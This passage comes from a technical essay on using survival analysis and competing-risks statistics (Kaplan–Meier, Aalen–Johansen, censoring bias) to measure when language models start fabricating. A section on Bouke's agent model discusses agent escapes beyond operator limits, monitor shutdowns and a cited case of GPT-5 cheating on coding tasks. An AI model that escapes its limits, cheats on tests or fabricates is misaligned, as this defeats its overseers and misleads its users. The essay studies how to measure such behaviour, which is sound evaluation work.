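|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop truncated replies | 0.601 | 0.110 | 0.653 | 0.162 |
| Treat them as complete | 0.527 | 0.036 | 0.598 | 0.107 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.011 | 0.466 | 0.025 |

The Kaplan–Meier error was less than a third of the next best method's in both splits. The benefit comes from replies to prompts longer than 256 tokens, because only those replies can be cut off before token 256. The status of all other replies at that token is known. If all the replies had shared a cap of 256 tokens or more, treating the truncated ones as complete would have given exactly the right answer at token 256.

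Both Kaplan–Meier estimates are slightly too low, perhaps by chance or perhaps because caps set by prompt length are not independent of how long the reply would have been. The comparison covers one data set and one position, and Nagpal gives no confidence intervals. It also measures an event that every reply reached. In an honesty evaluation, many outputs would never contain a fabrication, however long they were allowed to run, so there is no comparable "true length" to check the curve against.

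### When few outputs remain at risk

The usual measure of uncertainty for the curve is Greenwood's formula, which estimates the variance of S as

S² × [d₁/(n₁(n₁ − d₁)) + d₂/(n₂(n₂ − d₂)) + … + d_k/(n_k(n_k − d_k))].

Kaplan and Meier derived this variance formula for their estimate; Greenwood had earlier derived a very similar one for actuarial life tables. The square root of the variance is the standard error. Without censoring, the formula reduces to S(1 − S)/n, the ordinary variance of a proportion.

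Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95 percent interval, but near the ends of the scale this can run below 0 or above 1. An encyclopedia article, *Kaplan–Meier Estimator*, recommends an interval that stays within bounds and works well in quite small samples. With σ for the standard error, its limits are

S^exp(±1.96 × σ/(S ln S)).

The table gives the results for the running example, restated as the share of outputs that fabricated. The last column gives the number of uncensored outputs that would have the same standard error, a measure from Kaplan and Meier.

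| By token | Fabricated | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent uncensored sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 3.0 points | 6–18% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 4.7 points | 20–38% | 92 |
| 1,500 | 46% | 6.9 points | 34–60% | 53 |
| 2,000 | 73% | 8.0 points | 57–87% | 31 |

At token 2,000, the estimate from the 100 outputs is only as precise as one from 31 complete outputs. The last stretch, with 14 outputs at risk, accounts for 82 percent of the sum in Greenwood's formula. If eight of those 14 outputs, rather than seven, had contained a fabrication, the estimate would have risen from 73 to 77 percent. One more or one fewer fabrication in the first stretch would have changed the estimate by 0.3 percentage points if the later hazards had stayed the same.

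This also limits how much short outputs can improve precision at the end of the curve. Suppose the fabrications and clean endings before token 1,000 were split evenly between the two caps. The 50 outputs with the longer cap would then, on their own, give a standard error of 6.6 points at token 1,000 and 8.2 at token 2,000. Adding the other 50 would reduce these to 4.7 and 8.0. In Kaplan and Meier's example, the 1,000 extra items reduce the standard error of two-year survival from 3.6 to 2.4 points, but even a million of them could not bring it much below 2.3, because the second-year factor is estimated from 30 items. An evaluator who cares about late fabrications should use the budget to let more outputs run long.

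Greenwood's formula can give an undefined or misleadingly small standard error at the end of a curve. If the only output at risk fabricates, the estimated survival drops to zero and the formula divides by zero. If no output fabricates in a stretch, the standard error stays the same, however few outputs were at risk. Had none of the last 14 outputs fabricated, the curve would have stayed flat at 0.54 with the same standard error as at token 1,500. Yet with a true hazard of 19 percent over that stretch, all 14 would reach the end without fabricating about one time in twenty. A published curve should therefore come with the number of outputs at risk at several positions, so that readers can see where it is based on few outputs.

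The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, which is doubtful when several answer the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues generated ten responses per question from each configuration. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew questions at random and kept all the responses to each one together, so that ten similar answers to one question would not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

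### When there is no median

The median onset is the first position where the survival curve falls to one half or below. In the running example, the curve is at 0.54 at token 1,500 and 0.27 at token 2,000, so the median lies between those two positions. The range consistent with the confidence limits is wider, because the lower limit drops below one half between tokens 1,001 and 1,500.

If the curve never falls to one half, the median can't be estimated from the data. This happened when Bogdanov and colleagues studied agents that could take a small reward early or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Because 82.4 percent of the agents waited to the end, the pooled curve stays above 0.82. The paper nevertheless reports a median of about 17 steps, which it describes as the median among agents that took the small reward.

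Its other figures rule that out. Agents waited 16.47 steps on average, and those that held out contribute at least 15.7 steps to that average. The agents that gave in therefore waited less than 5 steps on average, but a median of 17 would require their average to be at least 8.5. The figure of 17 is probably an average of medians from separate experimental conditions, with the 20-step limit used in place of the median wherever the curve stayed above one half.

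Li and colleagues mark the problem more openly. They followed conversations for eight turns and report a median of "8.0+" for two of their four models in the lowest-risk conversations. For the riskiest conversations, the medians range from 4.1 to 4.6 turns. The plus sign means that the true value lies beyond the end of the data, so such a value should not go into an average or a difference between models.

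If the curve ends above one half, an evaluator cannot estimate the median but can report an earlier quantile. In the running example with every output capped at 1,000 tokens, the curve falls to 0.72, so the position by which a quarter of outputs would have fabricated lies between tokens 501 and 1,000.

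## Outputs that finish without the behaviour

The 73 percent estimate for the running example treats the 25 outputs that finished without a fabrication as if a cap had stopped them. An output that a cap stops at token 700 might have included a fabrication later, at token 900 for example. That can't happen when the model itself ends the output at token 700, because the output is already complete.

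In medical statistics, a competing risk is an event that rules out the event of interest. *Competing Risks* (Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, 2025) contrasts this with censoring. A censored patient remains at risk after observation stops, but a patient who has had a competing event is no longer at risk. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a registry of people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that can lead to blood cancer. One patient was alive and free of blood cancer when last seen at 509 months of age. Another died at 522 months without having developed it. The Kaplan–Meier method treats both patients the same way, although only the first could still develop blood cancer.

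When an evaluator tests single outputs for fabrication, an output that ends naturally without fabrication is a competing event. In a conversation, the user may write again and give the model further chances to fabricate, so the evaluator should keep the clock running into the next turn.

### The hazard and the share

An evaluator may want to know the hazard, which is how likely a model is to start fabricating while it is still writing. They may instead want the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all outputs that contain a fabrication by a given position.

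When outputs can end in several ways, each ending has its own hazard. In the second stretch of the running example, 16 of the 80 outputs at risk fabricated and 8 ended cleanly, giving hazards of 20 percent for fabrication and 10 percent for a clean ending. Treating the clean endings as censored does not distort the fabrication hazard, because a finished output leaves the at-risk count either way. But an evaluator who multiplies the survival rates across stretches would be wrong to treat the result as a share of outputs.

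*Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) recommends hazards for questions about causes and cumulative incidence for questions about absolute risk. An engineer testing whether a new training method makes a model less prone to invent court cases as it writes therefore needs the hazard, while a law firm estimating how many of its memos will cite an invented case needs the cumulative incidence.

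The hazard of an event and the share of subjects who experience it can change separately. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which untreated patients die of lung cancer at twice the rate they die of other causes. In the long run, two thirds die of lung cancer and one third of something else. A treatment that only halves the hazard of lung cancer death makes the two outcomes equally common. The share of patients who die of other causes rises from 33 to 50 percent, although the hazard of those deaths has not changed.

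### The Aalen–Johansen estimate

The standard estimate of cumulative incidence comes from a 1978 paper by Aalen and Johansen. For each stretch, the estimate multiplies the share of outputs that get that far by the hazard of fabrication there, then adds up the results.

Let n be the number of outputs at risk at the start of stretch t, f the number that first fabricate in it, and c the number that end cleanly in it. F, C and S are the estimated shares of all outputs that have fabricated, ended cleanly and remained open. At the start, S is 1 and the others are 0. Each stretch then updates them:

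F(t) = F(t−1) + S(t−1) × f/n

C(t) = C(t−1) + S(t−1) × c/n

S(t) = S(t−1) × (1 − (f + c)/n).

S here falls at clean endings as well as at fabrications, unlike the survival curve in the previous section. *ATLAS* (2026), which applies the same steps to simulated life histories, points out that both increments must use the value of S from before the update. The three shares then always add up to 1.

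| Tokens | Open at the start | Fabrication hazard | Clean-ending hazard | Fabricated by the end | Ended clean by the end | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 501–1,000 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 26% | 18% | 56% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 56% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 28% | 50% | 0% | 54% | 32% | 14% |

By token 2,000, an estimated 54 percent of outputs have fabricated, 32 percent have ended cleanly and 14 percent are still open.

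Simple counting gives the same answer. At token 1,000, 56 outputs were open. The cap stopped 28 of them and the other 28 continued, so each one that continued counts as two. The 14 fabrications after token 1,000 therefore count as 28, and adding the 26 earlier ones gives 54. The calculation still assumes independent censoring.

The estimate does not depend on where in a stretch the clean endings fell, although their position could move the Kaplan–Meier figure from 73 to 77 percent. The estimate's standard error is about 6 percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the variance comes from having only 28 outputs beyond token 1,000. Bouke recommends finding confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, or groups of runs that share a task.

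The final share of outputs that fabricate would be 68 percent if all the outputs still open at token 2,000 went on to fabricate, and 54 percent if none did. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 73 percent is above that range.

### Where the other 19 points come from

The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that outputs that ended cleanly would otherwise have fabricated at the same rate as those that continued, so it adds 19 percentage points for fabrications in text the model never wrote. In the first stretch, 10 percent of outputs ended cleanly. At the later hazards of 20, 25 and 50 percent, 70 percent of them would have fabricated by token 2,000, which adds 7 points. The 8 percent that ended cleanly in the second stretch add 5 points, and the 14 percent in the third add 7.

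Jeanselme and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let F_NC be the probability that the event would occur by time t if nothing else could prevent it, and F_C the cumulative incidence. Then

(F_NC − F_C) / F_NC = Pr(a competing event comes first | the event would have occurred by t).

In the running example, the left side is 19/73, or 26 percent, so about a quarter of the outputs that would have fabricated by token 2,000 if outputs never ended finished cleanly first. The gap is small early on (28 against 26 percent at token 1,000) because few outputs have finished by then.

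Danish health records show the same pattern. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in 156,245 people who had had a blood clot in a vein, and in a matched group from the general population. They treated deaths from other causes as the competing event.

| | Died of other causes | Kaplan–Meier | Aalen–Johansen |
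|---|---|---|---|
| People with a clot | 48% | 30.7% | 23.5% |
| Matched group | 30% | 23.2% | 20.2% |

The overestimate was larger in the group where more people died of other causes. As a result, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the difference between the groups was 7.5 points, more than twice the Aalen–Johansen estimate of 3.3 points. The Kaplan–Meier method would similarly distort a comparison between two language models that finish their outputs at different rates.

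A plain fraction can be much more accurate than a Kaplan–Meier estimate. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, compared methods on 186 kinds of side effect in 17 clinical trials, with the Aalen–Johansen estimate as the benchmark. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was about 1.2 times as high as the benchmark on average and up to five times as high in the worst case. The plain fraction of patients with an observed side effect had an average error under 5 percent, though it was too low by a factor of three in the worst case.

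The plain fraction counts cut-off outputs as clean, which gave 40 percent in the running example. It handles competing endings correctly but censoring incorrectly, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate does the reverse. If every output runs to its natural end, the plain fraction is correct and equals the Aalen–Johansen estimate. An evaluator with only a few cut-off outputs may therefore make the result worse by switching from a plain fraction to a Kaplan–Meier curve.

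### A world where outputs never end

The Kaplan–Meier figure could still interest an evaluator as a hypothetical risk. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) describes it as the risk in a world where the competing causes do not exist.

Koller and colleagues doubt that a world without the competing event is well defined. They note that if nobody died of lung cancer, the death rate from other causes would depend on why. A new chemotherapy would not change that rate, but if people had given up smoking, fewer would die of heart disease too. The same problem arises with model outputs. An evaluator could keep a model from finishing by blocking its end-of-text token or by asking for a longer answer. Blocking the token might produce padding or repetition, while asking for a longer answer might produce more factual claims, so the later hazard of fabrication would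 probably differ between the two.

According to Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A Review on Competing Risks Methods for Survival Analysis*, estimating the hypothetical risk requires untestable assumptions, such as independence between the times at which the events would have occurred. Independence may not hold here, because a model may well finish early when it has no more accurate information to give, which is also when it would have been most likely to fabricate.

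### The target decides which endings compete

An ending that is a competing event in one evaluation may be the target behaviour in another. In every row of the table, a cap that stops an output before the target appears censors that output.

| Target behaviour | Competing endings | Events that do not stop the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A clean natural end, or a refusal that ends the output | A refusal of one part, after which the model continues |
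| Refusal | Completed compliance | A fabrication |
| Deceptive final answer | An honest final answer, or a refusal that ends the output | A deceptive plan in the reasoning |

A refusal in the first sentence usually ends the output and so prevents any fabrication. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and answers the other 60, with a fabrication in 30 of the answers. The cumulative incidence of fabrication, with refusal as a competing ending, is 30 percent of all prompts. An evaluator who deletes the refusals gets 50 percent, which is the rate among answers only and does not show that the model could reduce its fabrications by refusing more often.

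The reverse does not hold, because a model that invents a case at token 300 can still refuse to continue at token 800. Sørensen and colleagues use the term "semi-competing risks" for pairs of events where only one can rule out the other. An evaluator interested in both behaviours should therefore keep reading after the first fabrication to record any later refusal.

Partial refusals are harder to classify. Rufibach and colleagues quote a definition under which an event competes if it rules out the event of interest or fundamentally alters its probability. Satagopan and colleagues apply that broader idea to women who have their ovaries removed as a precaution, which greatly reduces the risk of ovarian cancer. A model that declines the riskiest part of a task also has fewer later chances to fabricate, but it is still writing, and ending observation at that point would discard any fabrications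 that follow. The narrower rule that Rufibach and colleagues used in their trials suits outputs better, because under it an event competes only if it prevents the target event from occurring or from being recorded.

Jiang and colleagues treat correct and incorrect completion of mathematics answers as competing endings. The hazard of a correct completion rose early and then fell for all ten model configurations. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, the hazard of an incorrect completion eventually overtook it, so answers that finished late were more often wrong than right. Accuracy among finished answers therefore depends on the length cap, even for the same model.

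When the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models failed, they mostly gave wrong answers, while several stronger models more often ran out of tokens. A single success rate would not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

### Fewer fabrications from shorter outputs

A model can lower its share of fabricating outputs by writing less. Suppose two models both have a fabrication hazard of 5 percent per 100 tokens, and fabricating does not affect when an output ends. In the table, one model has a clean-ending hazard of 5 percent per 100 tokens and the other has one of 15 percent.

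| | Wordy model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication hazard per 100 tokens | 5% | 5% |
| Clean-ending hazard per 100 tokens | 5% | 15% |
| Outputs with a fabrication by token 2,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Outputs that ever contain a fabrication | 50% | 25% |
| Average length of an output | 2,000 tokens | 667 tokens |

The terse model fabricates in half as many outputs, but its fabrication rate per token is no lower. Users who want a short answer receive fewer fabrications. However, a user who needs 2,000 tokens of material has to request about three outputs, and the chance that at least one contains a fabrication is 58 percent if the outputs are independent.

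An evaluator can recover the target event's hazard by dividing its cumulative incidence by the average length at risk. *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* (2026) shows that this ratio equals the hazard when hazards are constant, however common the competing events are. The wordy model has a cumulative incidence of 50 percent over an average of 1,000 tokens at risk, and the terse model has 25 percent over 500. The hazard is therefore 5 percent per 100 tokens for both models.

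When the hazard changes along the output, the ratio is an average over the text at risk. In the running example, this average is about 20 percent per 500 tokens, although the hazard rises from 10 to 50 percent. A terse model has a larger share of its text in the early stretches, so even this average can make it look better if the hazard rises with length. Latouche argues in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards* for analysing hazards and cumulative incidence side by side. For a fabrication test, that means publishing both hazards for each stretch as well as the final shares.

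### Bouke's model of AI agents

Bouke's competing-hazards model is the closest published application to AI agents. It measures time by the number of attempts an agent makes at a task, up to a budget of K. A run can end in authorised completion, a safe stop or an escape. In a safe stop, the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person. In an escape, an action takes effect outside the limits set by the operator. Shutdown by a monitor is a fourth possible ending. If the budget runs out before any of these happens, the run is right-censored.

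If the environment blocks an out-of-scope action, the run continues. Bouke therefore splits the escape hazard into the probability that the agent attempts such an action and the probability that the attempt succeeds. In one test Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs but carried them out in 41 percent.

Let e be the hazard of escape at each attempt and h the total hazard of all the endings. If both are constant, the cumulative incidence of escape after K attempts is

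F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The fraction e/h is the share of runs that would escape with an unlimited budget. The bracketed term is the share of runs that have ended in any way by attempt K. If escape is the only possible ending, e/h is 1 and every run eventually escapes, however small the hazard.

Bouke compares two cases in which escape and completion are equally likely and no other ending occurs. After ten attempts, 9.1 percent of runs have escaped if each hazard is 1 percent, and 44.6 percent if each is 10 percent. Both cases would reach 50 percent with an unlimited budget, but the first would do so much more slowly. The ratio of the hazards is therefore not enough to predict the result of a test with a fixed budget.

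The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps escapes below a chosen limit. For a limit of 10 percent, that budget is 11 attempts in the slow case and one in the fast case. An evaluator could calculate a maximum output length for fabrications in the same way.

By the same formula, dropping cut-off outputs estimates the eventual share correctly if censoring is independent and the ratio of fabrications to clean endings stays the same along the output. In the running example, the at-risk counts add up to 222, so pooling all stretches gives constant hazards of 40/222 for fabrication and 25/222 for a clean ending. The eventual share e/h is then 40/65, or 62 percent, the same rate obtained earlier by dropping the cut-offs. In this example, however, the ratio varies from 1 to 1 in the first stretch to 7 to 0 in the last.

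Assuming constant hazards also gets the timing wrong. The pooled hazards imply that 18 percent of outputs fabricate by token 500 and 46 percent by token 2,000, compared with Aalen–Johansen estimates of 10 and 54 percent. Rufibach and colleagues found that the assumption did little harm in clinical trials as long as the analysis allowed for competing events. Jiang and colleagues' results are less reassuring for short outputs. They predicted how often at least one of ten answers would be correct within a given number of tokens:

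| Token limit | Observed | Constant hazards | Changing hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10.5% | 21.9% | 10.3% |
| 4,096 | 95.8% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

Assuming constant hazards gave slightly better predictions at the full limit but predicted twice the observed rate at 256 tokens. A model needs some minimum length to solve a problem, so the early hazard of a correct completion is close to zero.

If a model becomes more likely to stop safely at each attempt, a smaller share of runs will end in the behaviour, even if its hazard per attempt stays the same. Bouke cites a coding test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of tasks with contradictory requirements, but on only 9 percent once it could flag a task for a person. More frequent stopping could explain the drop even if the hazard of cheating did not change. But if the hazards were constant across attempts and every run continued to its end,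 the other endings would have to become about twelve times as likely per attempt. The new option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat at each attempt, and the overall rates cannot separate the two effects.

An evaluator who has a record of each attempt can use the Aalen–Johansen estimate without assuming constant hazards. Bouke's main condition is that the budget is fixed in advance and does not depend on what the agent does. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently as it nears the limit. The estimate is still valid for that budget, but it may not predict what the agent would do with a larger one.

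## When being cut off is related to the behaviour

Bouke asks for a budget fixed in advance because a limit that depends on the output can selectively cut off the riskiest or the safest outputs. The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates both use the outputs that continue past a position to represent those that a cap stopped there. If the two groups differ in how likely they are to fabricate later, both estimates are wrong, and a larger sample will not correct them.

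### The assumption of independent censoring

Let T be the stretch in which an output's first fabrication would fall, and C the last stretch that the evaluator can read. Censoring is independent if, for every stretch t,

Pr(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

Here T ≥ t means that the output is at risk when stretch t begins. The left side is the hazard among the at-risk outputs that the evaluator can still read. The right side is what the hazard would be if no cap had stopped any output. When outputs can also end cleanly, the hazard of a clean ending must meet the same condition.

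Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999) state the condition in *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs* that the censored cases cannot be an especially high-risk or low-risk group. If caps tend to stop outputs that were about to fabricate, the remaining outputs are safer than average, so the estimated hazard is too low and the survival curve too high. If caps tend to stop safe outputs, both errors are reversed. Statisticians call both situations informative censoring.

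In the running example, the assumption concerns how the 28 outputs that the cap stopped at token 1,000 compare with the 28 that continued. The cut-off outputs need not resemble outputs that had already finished. An output that ended naturally at token 700 was no longer at risk at token 1,000, so it has no bearing on what happens after that.

### Why the data cannot confirm it

Of the 28 outputs that continued, 14 fabricated by token 2,000. The Aalen–Johansen estimate of 54 percent assumes that 14 of the 28 that were cut off would have done the same. The recorded data are equally consistent with a true share of 40 percent, if none of those 28 would have fabricated by then, or 68 percent, if all of them would have.

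Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved a general version of this. He considered an animal exposed to several causes of death, each of which would kill it at some time if no other did. An observer sees only the earliest of these times, just as an evaluator sees only the onset or the cut, whichever comes first. Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of observed deaths, one can calculate hazards for unrelated causes that reproduce the pattern exactly. A model that assumes independence therefore fits every data set perfectly, even when the causes are closely related, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumption.

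The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the probability of escaping the first cause until time t₁ and the second until time t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂).

Because of the last term, animals that would escape the second cause for longer are more vulnerable to the first. If only the first cause acted, 67 percent of animals would survive to time 4 and 45 percent to time 8. An analyst who assumed the two causes were independent would calculate 30 percent and 2 percent. Tsiatis assumed the analyst knows the observed pattern exactly, so none of the difference comes from sampling error.

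Explanatory variables, such as a patient's age or a prompt's length, can help, but only with further assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such variables overturn Tsiatis's result. These conditions apply within two standard families of regression model, so the analyst has to assume instead that the model is correct.

An evaluator has an advantage over a doctor here because the evaluator sets the caps on output length. If the evaluator draws each cap at random before generation starts, and the model doesn't know it, censoring is independent by design when time is measured in tokens. Independence fails when the point where an output is cut off depends on something related to the prompt or the text.

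### Long prompts and long reasoning

The prompt and output share the context window, so the cap on output length can depend on the prompt's length. Anthropic shows developers how to get as many output tokens as the window allows without calculating the length of the prompt. This is convenient for a chatbot but can bias an evaluation.

Suppose 100 prompts contain a long document to summarise, which leaves room for 500 tokens of output. Another 100 short prompts ask for facts from memory and leave room for 1,000. The hazard of fabrication per 500 tokens is 5 percent for the summaries and 20 percent for the answers from memory, and no output ends early. In the first 500 tokens, 25 of the 200 outputs fabricate. After that, only 80 answers from memory are still at risk, and 16 of them fabricate. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 30 percent of outputs would fabricate by token 1,000. The true figure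 is 23 percent, because the estimate applies the 20 percent hazard to the truncated summaries, whose hazard would have stayed at 5 percent.

The estimated hazard also rises, from 12.5 to 20 percent, although the true hazard is constant within each kind of prompt. An evaluator could mistake this rise for evidence that the model gets worse as it writes. If the two hazards were swapped, so that the long prompts were riskier, the estimate would be 17 percent and the hazard would appear to fall.

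Hidden reasoning has a similar effect if it counts toward the cap and the clock starts at the first visible token. Models usually reason for longer about harder problems. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on programming problems. A distilled 7B DeepSeek model averaged about 4,100 reasoning tokens on HumanEval, where it solved 78 percent of the problems, and about 10,200 on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 32.5 percent. Under a shared cap, the hardest questions therefore leave the least room for an answer. If a model also fabricates most on hard questions, the cap cuts off the answers most prone to fabrication earliest, and the estimate for later text comes mainly from easy questions.

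### Loops

Many outputs reach the cap because the model keeps repeating a passage. Huang and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 1,597 programming problems with a cap of 16,384 tokens, which cut off 3,298 outputs, or 23 percent. The share cut off ranged from 0.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on HumanEval to 52.7 percent for the distilled 7B model on LiveCodeBench. Of the cut-off outputs, 2,848 (86 percent) contained some sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The true share with loops is probably higher, since the team found more loops when they read the rest. Nine in ten of the cut-off outputs came from LiveCodeBench, so the 86 percent mainly describes hard coding problems.

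Loops are at least as common among the cut-off outputs of chat models that do not reason first. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the reviewers who worked with De Negri and colleagues found loops in 140 of 149 capped outputs from Apertus, 417 of 425 from Llama and 444 of 450 from Mistral. On the main test prompts, only 3 to 9 percent of all outputs looped. Half of those loops had begun by about token 820 for Apertus, 1,140 for Llama and 410 for Mistral, so nine tenths of the typical looping output from Mistral was repetition.

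An output that loops from token 410 to token 4,096 adds almost 3,700 tokens of apparently clean text to the record, but the model makes no new claims in them. If the repeated passage contains a fabrication, the fabrication's onset is where the passage first appeared.

A higher cap may only give the model more room to repeat itself. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains how this happens under top-p sampling, a common way of choosing the next token. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and picks one of those. Each repetition tends to make the model more confident in the next. Once the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only candidate left, and the loop is locked. Chen and Wang had eleven open models process passages repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of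 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions. None were locked when the software could pick any token.

If a model is permanently stuck in a loop, it can't fabricate anything new however high the cap is, so the start of the loop is a competing event. Recording the output as censored at the cap would wrongly imply that a fabrication could still follow. This holds only for the decoding settings used in the evaluation. Chen and Wang used a penalty that grew each time the same text recurred, and it reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 150 to none in 1,800 outputs. An evaluator who wants to know what users will see should use the same settings as the product.

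If the caps are random, looping leaves censoring independent, because the outputs stopped at token 1,000 should contain about as many loops as those that continue. Censoring can become dependent if the evaluator tries to correct for loops by censoring each output where its loop began, because looping depends on the prompt. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested models on problems from a school mathematics contest. With the most probable token chosen at every step, one small model looped in 51 percent of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13 percent of its answers to the 20 easiest. If the model also fabricates more on hard prompts, censoring at the loop removes the riskier outputs and makes the later hazard look too low.

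The format of an answer also affects how often a model loops. Under default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs on prose prompts and in 21 percent of its outputs on prompts for structured text, such as data records. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7 and 16 percent. A list of court cases with names, dates and citations resembles structured text, and the model can fabricate details on every line.

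### Outputs stopped because of their content

Where a safety classifier stops a response depends on the text. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response that a classifier stops partway still counts as successful, even in batch jobs, so a script that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic also recommends retrying such requests on another Claude model, which developers can automate. Evaluators should turn automatic retries off, or the results for one model will include text from another.

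How to classify these stops depends on what the evaluator is measuring. For a product that always runs with the classifier, a stop is a competing ending, because the user will never see the rest of the response. Bouke classifies a monitor that ends an agent's run in the same way. For the model by itself, the stop is censoring, and it is very unlikely to be independent. If the evaluator is measuring refusals in the model's own words, the classifier may well stop responses that the model was about to abandon, which would make the estimated refusal rate too low. The direction of the bias is harder to predict for fabrication, since a classifier of dangerous content may stop a response because of its topic, whether or not the facts are right.

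Human evaluators can cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator reads the 56 outputs still at risk at token 1,000 in the running example and, to save money, stops the 28 that look most careful. The other 28 continue, and 14 of them fabricate. The estimate is again 54 percent. If only 4 of the stopped outputs would have fabricated, the true share is 44 percent, so the estimate is too high. Stopping the outputs that look worst would instead make it too low.

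Stopping an output after its first fabrication does not distort the onset curve, because the record already contains that fabrication. But the evaluator will not learn whether the model would have retracted it.

### Length and error

Longer outputs are more likely to reach the cap, and in some tests they are also more likely to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well answer length alone identifies hallucinations in short question answering. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 67 percent of the time for a Llama model and 69 percent for a Mistral model. These figures may not apply to research reports, because the paper counted refusals as wrong and the answers it tested were much shorter.

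Huang and colleagues found a larger gap on one easy programming problem, where the distilled 7B model's failed runs averaged 2,037 tokens and its successful runs 850. The token cap itself causes part of that gap, because a run that reaches the cap usually contains no finished program and so counts as a failure with the maximum length.

If every output has the same token cap, a link between length and error does not bias a Kaplan–Meier curve that measures time in tokens, because truncation removes no output from observation before the cap, however long it would have been. The link does bias the estimate if the evaluator drops the cut-off outputs, and it can do so if the evaluator measures time in claims instead of tokens.

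### Counting claims under a token cap

Suppose every output runs to a cap of 1,000 tokens. Half the outputs are dense, with 50 claims and a 1 percent chance of a first fabrication at each claim. The other half are sparse, with 10 claims and a 5 percent chance at each. If time is measured in claims, the cap stops the dense outputs at claim 50 and the sparse ones at claim 10.

| | Dense outputs | Sparse outputs | True average | Kaplan–Meier |
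|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean after 10 claims | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Clean after 50 claims | 61% | 8% | 34% | 50% |

The estimate is right up to claim 10, while both kinds of output are at risk. After that, only dense outputs remain, and the estimate applies their low hazard to everyone:

0.75 × 0.99^40 = 0.50.

If the sparse outputs had continued to the 50th claim at their own hazard rate, only 8 percent of them would still be clean. The average would then be 34 percent, so the estimate is 16 points too high.

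The censoring is informative here only because time is measured in claims rather than tokens. A dense output makes a claim every 20 tokens and a sparse one every 100, but the chance of a first fabrication per 100 tokens is almost the same, 4.9 percent for dense outputs and 5 percent for sparse ones. The cap also stops every output at the same token position, so a curve plotted against tokens correctly shows 60 percent still clean at token 1,000.

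The direction of the error depends on which outputs are riskier per claim. If the dense outputs had the 5 percent hazard and the sparse ones the 1 percent hazard, the true figure at claim 50 would still be 34 percent, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 10 percent. The size of the error depends on how much the outputs differ. With 50 claims at 1 percent in half the outputs and 25 claims at 2 percent in the rest, the estimate is 54 percent and the true figure is 48 percent.

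Some health economists met this problem in the 1990s when they used survival analysis to estimate the cost of treating patients. They replaced survival time with accumulated cost, and treated patients who were still alive at the end of a study as censored at their bill so far. According to Lin (2000), Lin and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that this is invalid even if observation ends at random. The bill at censoring is related to the final bill, because a patient who leaves the study with a small bill probably accumulates costs slowly and would also have had a small bill at death.

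Etzioni and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients to show the effect. Survival times and censoring times were independent, and half the patients cost $1 a month and half cost $10. The Kaplan–Meier curve for time was almost exactly right, but the curve for cost was much too high. When the rates were $1 and $2, the bias was slight. They conclude that some bias is likely unless all patients accumulate costs in the same way over time. In an evaluation, the equivalent condition is that all outputs make claims at the same pace.

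Estimation is therefore safest when progress through an output is measured in the same unit as the cap. The true figure of 34 percent also covers text far longer than any in the data, because a sparse output would need 5,000 tokens to reach claim 50.

### A model that knows its budget

Random caps do not guarantee independent censoring if the model knows its cap. A model told to stay within 1,000 tokens may hurry near the limit, and an agent with two attempts left may take risks it would avoid with twenty. The hazard of the behaviour at a given position then depends on how much of the budget remains.

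In the next example, the hazard is 5 percent per 500 tokens, except in the last 500 tokens before the limit, where it is 20 percent. Each of the two limits applies to half the outputs, and no output ends before reaching its limit.

| Tokens | Hazard with a limit of 1,000 | Hazard with a limit of 2,000 | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 501–1,000 | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1,001–1,500 | – | 5% | 5% |
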